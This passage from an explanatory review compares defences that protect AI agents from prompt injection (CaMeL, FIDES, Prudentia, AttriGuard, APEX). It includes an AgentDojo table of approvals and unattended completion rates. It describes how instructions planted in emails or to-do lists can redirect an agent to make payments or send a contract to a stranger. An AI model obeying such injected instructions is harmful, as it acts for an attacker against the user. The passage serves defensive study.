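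### Do strict designs block open-ended work?

He and colleagues object that CaMeL's planner never sees the results of its steps, so it can't change its plan when a search finds something unexpected, even though people use agents largely because they can't specify every step in advance. FIDES's losses in banking and Slack, where more than two-fifths of the tasks depend on data, support the objection.

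Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares a strict agent working alone with an undefended agent whose actions a careful company would have a person approve. They counted those approvals on AgentDojo and built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the security rules and tries to avoid breaking them. The table gives results with the model o3-mini.

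| Design | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy, nothing hidden | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

On this measure, agents with strict designs do more work unattended. This argument is convincing for a company that would otherwise ask a person to approve every payment and message. It is less convincing when the alternative is an automatic check like the one in Claude Code, which rarely interrupts anyone but can miss attacks.

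Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the employee approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, but one careless click then marks every line as trusted, including any that a stranger added. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would catch a malicious request. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused an obviously dangerous command, which makes that assumption doubtful.

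Better models should let agents complete some of the tasks that these defences now prevent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and predicts that it will complete more tasks as models get better at writing plans and code. FIDES's improvement with o1 is consistent with this, and today's models are far more capable than o1. But a better planner still can't follow steps that it isn't allowed to read.

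Looser designs don't fully solve that problem either. AttriGuard excludes tasks in which the user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list that an attacker can edit, and APEX can't fully express such tasks in its contract. If the employee has told the agent to do whatever an email asks, they have also authorised any line an attacker adds to it. The looser designs do have an advantage in the cases in between, such as a research assistant that chooses its next search from the page it has just read.

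APEX suggests making the delegation more precise by specifying who may give instructions and which actions those instructions may lead to. The employee could let the print shop's emails trigger only payments to the shop's existing account, up to 500 euros. A forged email could still cause an unnecessary payment to the shop, but it couldn't make the agent send the contract to a stranger.
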